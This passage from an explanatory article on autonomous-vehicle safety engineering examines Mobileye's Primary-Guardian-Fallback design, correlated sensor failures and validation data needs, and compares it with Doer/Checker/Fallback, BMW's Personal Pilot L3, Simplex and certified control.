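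Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation further, but not to the level of independent subsystems. A special training objective could reduce it to zero but made the networks less accurate. These were simple networks that got a tenth of the letters wrong, and Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The results do show that networks built separately can still have correlated failures.

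Making the subsystems as different as possible can also cause needless stops, as it does with inexact voting. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes the same drawback in a related design.

### How much testing independence saves

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page puts the validation data needed for each channel at tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a single fused system. A rough calculation gives similar figures. To show with 95% confidence that a system's MTBF is at least $N$ hours, engineers have to run it for about $3N$ hours without a failure. Shashua's target of 50 million hours would therefore take about 150 million hours of testing. If there are two independent channels and each hour counts as one trial, the target allows each channel to fail about once every 7,000 hours, since 7,000 times 7,000 is roughly 50 million. Each channel then needs about 21,000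 hours of testing.

Even a small correlation between the subsystems' failures greatly reduces this saving. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if two subsystems each fail with a small probability $p$ and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both fail is about $\rho p + p^2$. In their most favourable case, testing a complete perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Testing two subsystems would take 52 million frames if their failures were independent, but 37 billion if the correlation were only 0.01. The 1% of shared failures above produced almost exactly this correlation.

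Testing for independence does not solve the problem. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation to be low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Engineers would have to show an absence of joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures they were trying to avoid counting.

The BMW pedestrian example has the same weakness. Its predicted failure rate of 1.1 in 100,000 came from only 1,000 test encounters. If some condition blinded all three sensors once in 2,000 encounters, the vote would fail about 50 times in 100,000. But there is a 61% chance that this condition would not occur during the 1,000 test encounters, so the results could easily look the same. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first estimate.

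Even a single subsystem's failure rate is hard to measure. Mobileye tests perception software offline on recordings from billions of miles of driving by customers, so engineers can repeat the test after every update. But they need labels to identify the mistakes, and to measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they need labels that are wrong much less often than that. If the labelling system overlooks the same objects as the network, those misses are not counted. Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, recommended its safety management system in March 2026 after a year-long review, but the review covered processes, policies and responsibilities, not measured failure rates.

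### BMW's analysis of dependent failures

Werling and colleagues try to identify the dependencies and include them in the estimate. They start with one dangerous situation, such as a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and list the uncertain quantities that affect the outcome, including the distance at which each sensor detects the vehicle. Engineers use test-track experiments to find which conditions change these distances. They might vary the stopped vehicle's position and angle, their own car's speed, and the rain. They keep even a weak influence in the analysis if it affects several sensors, because it could raise the overall risk.

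Engineers next draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to the quantities they affect. If they have enough data on several quantities recorded together, they can estimate directly how those quantities vary together. Otherwise they draw the causal links they know about, and may add a common cause as a separate element. Rain, for example, shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery. Treating these two effects as independent would underestimate the risk, because late detection and long braking distances tend to coincide. A simulation then samples many random cases from the completed network to estimate the probability of an injury.

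For outright misses, the method splits the data by common cause and estimates a separate failure probability for each part. In an invented example, 1% of encounters with an obstacle happen in fog, and each of three sensors misses 5% of obstacles in fog and 0.05% otherwise. Each sensor then misses about 1 in 1,000 obstacles overall, so if their errors were independent, a majority vote would fail about 3 times in a million. In fog, however, the vote fails in 0.7% of encounters, which raises the overall figure to about 73 in a million. This happens even if the sensors' errors are independent within each kind of weather, because the same conditions are difficult for all of them.

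The analysis can include only causes that engineers have thought of, whereas Mobileye wants PGF to handle unforeseen failures. Some models assign a share of failures to unnamed common causes, as in the 1% calculation, but Werling and colleagues point out that such parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. A large fleet could help, because when two subsystems fail together and the third is right, their results will often conflict, and engineers can examine the recording to see which was correct. If all three make the same mistake, there will be no conflict to alert the engineers.

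## Similar designs and the evidence so far

Engineers combined a proposer, a checker and a backup long before Mobileye presented PGF in 2024. Four designs are especially similar to PGF: Doer/Checker/Fallback, which the industry group The Autonomous favours; the architecture of BMW's Personal Pilot L3; Simplex, an older design from control engineering; and certified control, a research proposal from MIT and its partners. They differ most in what has to work for the car to be safe.

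| Design | What proposes | What checks | What takes over | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGF | Primary | Guardian | Fallback, which answers the same question | The switch and any two of the three subsystems |
| Doer/Checker/Fallback | Doer | Checker with its own view of the surroundings | Fallback, which usually brings the car to a stop | The selector, and a checker that recognises dangerous plans |
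| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Comfort Channel, using all sensors | Separate radar, camera and lidar checks | A safe fallback trajectory | The switch and two of the three sensor channels |
| Simplex | Complex controller | A test of whether the backup could still recover | Simple, verified controller | The test, the backup and perception |
| Certified control | Main controller, which must supply evidence | Small monitor that checks the evidence | A safer action | The monitor, sensors and actuators |

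### Doer/Checker/Fallback

The Autonomous, a group TTTech Auto started in 2019, published *Safe Automated Driving: Requirements and Architectures* in late 2023. The report compares designs from the literature and from industry. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, a preview of a talk about the report, the comparison covered availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended functionality. The designs that came out best all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback.

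One similar design is by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* lists its parts as a Primary Driving System, a Monitoring System, a Fallback System and a Decision System, so two of Mobileye's three names, Primary and Fallback, were already in use.

The main difference from PGF is what happens after a rejection. In the version of Kopetz's design that Drago and colleagues analyse, the Fallback only plans ways to bring the car safely to a stop, so a false alarm from the checker ends the trip. In PGF, the Fallback performs the same task as the Primary, so the car can drive on and return to the Primary at a later decision, and a false alarm may go unnoticed. This requires Mobileye to build a second subsystem good enough to keep driving, which is much harder than building one that can only stop.

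Drago and colleagues compared two variants of Doer/Checker/Fallback with three-channel voting in a mathematical model of motorway driving. They assumed that each complex component fails once in 100,000 hours, that an eighth of these failures have a common cause, and that 30% of failed components produce wrong output while the rest produce none. The variant with separate checkers for the doer and the fallback was the safest. Voting kept the car running longest when healthy channels rarely disagreed, but it came last on both safety and reliability when they disagreed once in 10,000 hours.

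PGF was not in the comparison, but it avoids that weakness because a healthy Primary and a healthy Fallback can disagree without affecting the car. The rest of the ranking may not apply to PGF, because every failure in the model is permanent, whereas PGF is meant to handle misjudgements that may last only seconds.

The Autonomous also liked the pattern because it makes safety requirements easier to divide up. ISO 26262 grades these from A to D, with stricter development rules for higher grades, and two sufficiently independent components of grade B can sometimes meet a grade D requirement together. Werling and colleagues doubt this works for perception. Under the standard, each component should also meet the requirement by itself, and a sensor channel that occasionally misses a vehicle does not. They therefore conclude that every channel must keep the original grade. If the same reading applies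 to PGF, redundancy will save Mobileye some testing but won't let it develop each subsystem under less strict rules.

### BMW's Personal Pilot L3

BMW's eyes-off system, Personal Pilot L3, works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its Comfort Channel uses data from all its sensors to plan the drive. Separate radar, camera and lidar channels each check whether the car is staying within safety limits, and the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory if at least two find a violation. Werling and colleagues see "a strong resemblance" between this design and both Doer/Checker/Fallback and PGF.

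In PGF's terms, the Comfort Channel is the Primary and the three sensor checks together form the Guardian, which is wrong only if at least two of the checks are wrong. If each check is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, the Guardian is wrong about 3 times in a million. With a Primary and a Fallback that are also each wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the whole system would be wrong about once in a million, compared with 3 times for ordinary PGF. Almost all the remaining errors would come from the Primary and the Fallback failing together. The real gain must be smaller because the Comfort Channel uses the same sensors as the checks.

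BMW also has an easier problem. Its checks concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is too close to an obstacle. The stopping distances are also shorter in slow traffic: a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 23 metres from 60 km/h but needs 109 metres from 130 km/h. Success in traffic jams is therefore encouraging for this family of designs, but it is weak evidence that they would work in a robotaxi or in eyes-off driving at full motorway speed. Werling and colleagues report that Personal Pilot L3 is operating within expected norms, but they give no failure rates.

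### Simplex

Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems, goes further than either design by making the backup simple enough to verify. A complex controller runs the machine while the machine stays within a region from which a simple controller can always recover. At the edge of that region, the simple controller takes over. The Boeing 777 similarly has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

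If engineers can prove that the monitor never accepts a bad action and that the backup never fails, every term in the error formula for a Guardian with two kinds of error is zero. The machine will then be safe even if the complex controller is unreliable and the monitor constantly raises false alarms, although it will not be very useful under those conditions.

The proof has a gap for self-driving cars because the simple controller needs the positions of obstacles, which the original design takes from outside. Perception Simplex, a later version, closes part of this gap with a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx + b_0$, where $k$ and $b_0$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for $k$ and 10 cm for $b_0$, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 50 cm high from 40 metres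 away. A car braking at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 79 km/h, ignoring any delay. For an obstacle 30 cm high, the guaranteed distance falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 56 km/h.

The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the only response is a full stop. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to make the design less conservative by letting the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the learned layer the constraint that the action broke and requests another action. The safety layer imposes its own action only if the new one also fails. PGF could give the Primary a second attempt in the same way, though this would take time and give the Guardian another chance to accept a bad answer.

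The safety layer can also use the learned layer's lane detection, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues allow this because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's output, so a fault in one cannot spread to the other. But both may use the same sensor data, so dirt on a lens could disturb both. This independence is therefore weaker than the kind PGF's error formula assumes.

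### What PGF adds

Others noticed before Mobileye that comparing answers fails when several answers are acceptable. TrustMotion's *We need to have redundancy*, an account of a 2022 panel discussion, quotes Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University on designs that pair a doer with a checker. He argues that many functions have no "single right answer", so the checker should apply acceptance criteria to the plan. *The Safety Shell* describes an earlier design that, like Mobileye's, combines several perception channels with RSS. It has two separate safety channels beside the normal one and uses RSS as the safety check.

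Mobileye's way of presenting the checker does seem new. Engineers must be able to trust the checker in Simplex, whereas PGF treats it as one of three subsystems, any of which can fail, and the error bound holds whichever one does. PGF therefore extends the two-out-of-three vote and gives engineers a target for each subsystem. The mathematics is not specific to Mobileye, however. A Doer/Checker/Fallback system whose fallback gave an equally good answer would have the same error rate.

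PGF is also not the only design that applies the rule to intermediate results such as lanes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses Doer/Checker/Fallback as its reference design, whose checker examines both intermediate and final outputs.

PGF also fixes the roles in advance, which is not the only option. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, ran three driving systems, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated scenario. They found that switching systems at the right moment could make up for a weakness in the one in control, even if the replacement was less advanced overall. In their proposed design, Daruma, the systems evaluate one another's plans and models of the surroundings, and the one least likely to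 be wrong gets control. Daruma uses more information than PGF, but it replaces a single if-statement with a scoring method that engineers would have to validate.

### Can a Guardian be good enough?

Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot have all three of the properties it needs:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
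- **Honest:** it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk.
- **Sound:** it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

A monitor can have any two of three properties: verifiability, soundness and honesty. One that never lets the car move is verifiable, and it is sound because it never permits a dangerous maneuver. One that never intervenes is also verifiable, and it is honest because it never raises a false alarm. To be both sound and honest, a monitor has to tell real dangers from harmless ones, which takes sophisticated perception that nobody can verify.

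Their example is lidar in falling snow. A simple monitor might brake whenever 10% of the lidar points show something close ahead. It would then miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but make the car brake for snowflakes. Filtering out the snow would solve this but make the monitor too complex to verify.

For the Guardian, soundness means rarely accepting a bad answer, and honesty means rarely rejecting a good one. Mobileye needs both, so it has to give up verifiability. Chow and colleagues classify RSS the same way, as honest and sound but not verifiable, when it relies on the car's full perception. They think an unverifiable monitor adds little confidence beyond what a second implementation provides, and that people tend to overrate how much a second implementation provides.

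Mobileye could reply that PGF relies on a second and third implementation. Engineers only have to show that the Guardian is rarely wrong, say once in 1,000 cases, not that it is always right. About 3,000 representative cases without an error would be enough to show an error rate that low with 95% confidence. If the Guardian does fail, the car still makes the right decision as long as the other two subsystems work.

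This is a good answer to the claim that a monitor must be verifiable to be useful, but a measured error rate doesn't give the same kind of assurance as a proof. It applies only to conditions like those in the test, while a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. The answer also depends entirely on the three subsystems being independent, which is the premise that engineers find hardest to test.

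Chow and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the main controller must supply evidence that its action is safe. To drive straight on, it must submit a selection of lidar points, signed by the sensor so that the controller cannot invent them. Each point shows that nothing blocks the line between the sensor and the surface that reflected the light. The monitor only checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the lane densely enough. The controller can do the difficult work of filtering out snow, but if it has missed a car, it won't find points that show a clear path through that car. They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow.

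A Guardian could use the same principle for obstacles, which would make it much simpler. Lanes are harder to check. Chow and colleagues also use lidar to confirm that camera-based lane lines lie on the ground, but old markings at a roadworks site would pass this check even though the car should not follow them.

### Perception or driving policy?

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, found that failures of driving policy contributed far more to accident risk than failures of perception did, so the effort spent on perception may be going into the less important half of the problem.

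They used a mathematical model rather than simulating individual drives. In the model, a car moves at random between eight states, which depend on whether it is at a junction, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They took the rates at which cars move between these states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. The model gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, roughly a year of non-stop driving.

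When perception initially overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and the driving policy was perfect, the probability was 0.1% for a serious accident and 0.12% for a minor one. With perfect perception and a driving policy that failed at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour during hazards, the probabilities were 1.2% and just over 2%, about 12 and 17 times higher. Popov and colleagues describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, which is accurate only for their better perception system, which overlooked one hazard in 10,000.

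The perception and policy risks add up to about 3.4%. If PGF protected only perception, even perfect perception would reduce that total only to 3.2%. This rough estimate depends heavily on the assumed policy failure rate. At $10^{-6}$ per hour, the policy risk falls to about 0.3%, and perfect perception would remove around 40% of the total risk.

The model also greatly understates the danger of perception errors. In the perception experiment, the car always detects an overlooked hazard eventually, after an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds depending on the situation, and it cannot crash before then. In a later experiment, it can crash before detecting the hazard, but only at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, no higher than the rate for a hazard detected on time. A real car that has not noticed stationary traffic ahead is in much greater danger. The study therefore shows that a small policy failure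 rate can matter a great deal, but it does not show that perception matters less in real cars.

Fu and colleagues provide separate evidence that good perception is not enough. They describe a test car whose cameras correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian at a junction, but the system failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross, and the human driver had to take over. A Guardian that checked only lanes or detected objects would have approved everything up to that mistake.

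Mobileye relies on RSS for this half of the problem, though engineers still have to turn its rules into working software. Mobileye could add protection by applying PGF to whole trajectories, with a Guardian that makes its own predictions. In Popov and colleagues' model, safety monitors are part of the driving policy, so such a Guardian would lower the failure rate that dominated their results. *SafetyNet* offers some support for checking plans, because collisions in its simulations stayed close to zero with the fallback layer, however mature the learned planner was.

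### PGF in use

Mobileye plans to use PGF in Chauffeur, and it also develops Mobileye Drive for driverless vehicles such as robotaxis. In 2025 it published posts on the wider approach, including one on compound AI in July and one on eyes-off driving in October. It does not appear to have published a failure rate measured on a complete PGF system, or figures on how often the Guardian rejects the Primary and how often those rejections are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's announcement of the safety paper gives requirements but no results.

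Independent assessment is equally scarce. aeemobility summarises the paper's two requirements without testing whether the design meets them. Werling and colleagues mention PGF only to point out its resemblance to BMW's system.

The certificate that Mobileye received from TÜV SÜD in October 2026 covers its development process for automatic emergency braking and does not validate PGF. Emergency braking assists a driver who remains responsible for the car, so it can be useful even if it sometimes brakes too late. A driverless car needs a far lower failure rate than a driver-assistance system. For a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver, Werling and colleagues suggest that one failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable, a rate that ordinary road tests can demonstrate.

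Mobileye could collect some of the missing evidence fairly easily. It would need about 150,000 hours of driving without an injury accident to show with 95% confidence that its system at least matches the human rate of one such accident per 50,000 hours. A hundred vehicles driving ten hours a day would take five months, provided that the software did not change significantly during that time and no safety driver prevented an accident. The same fleet would need about 400 years to demonstrate the 50 million hours that Shashua called for in 2020.
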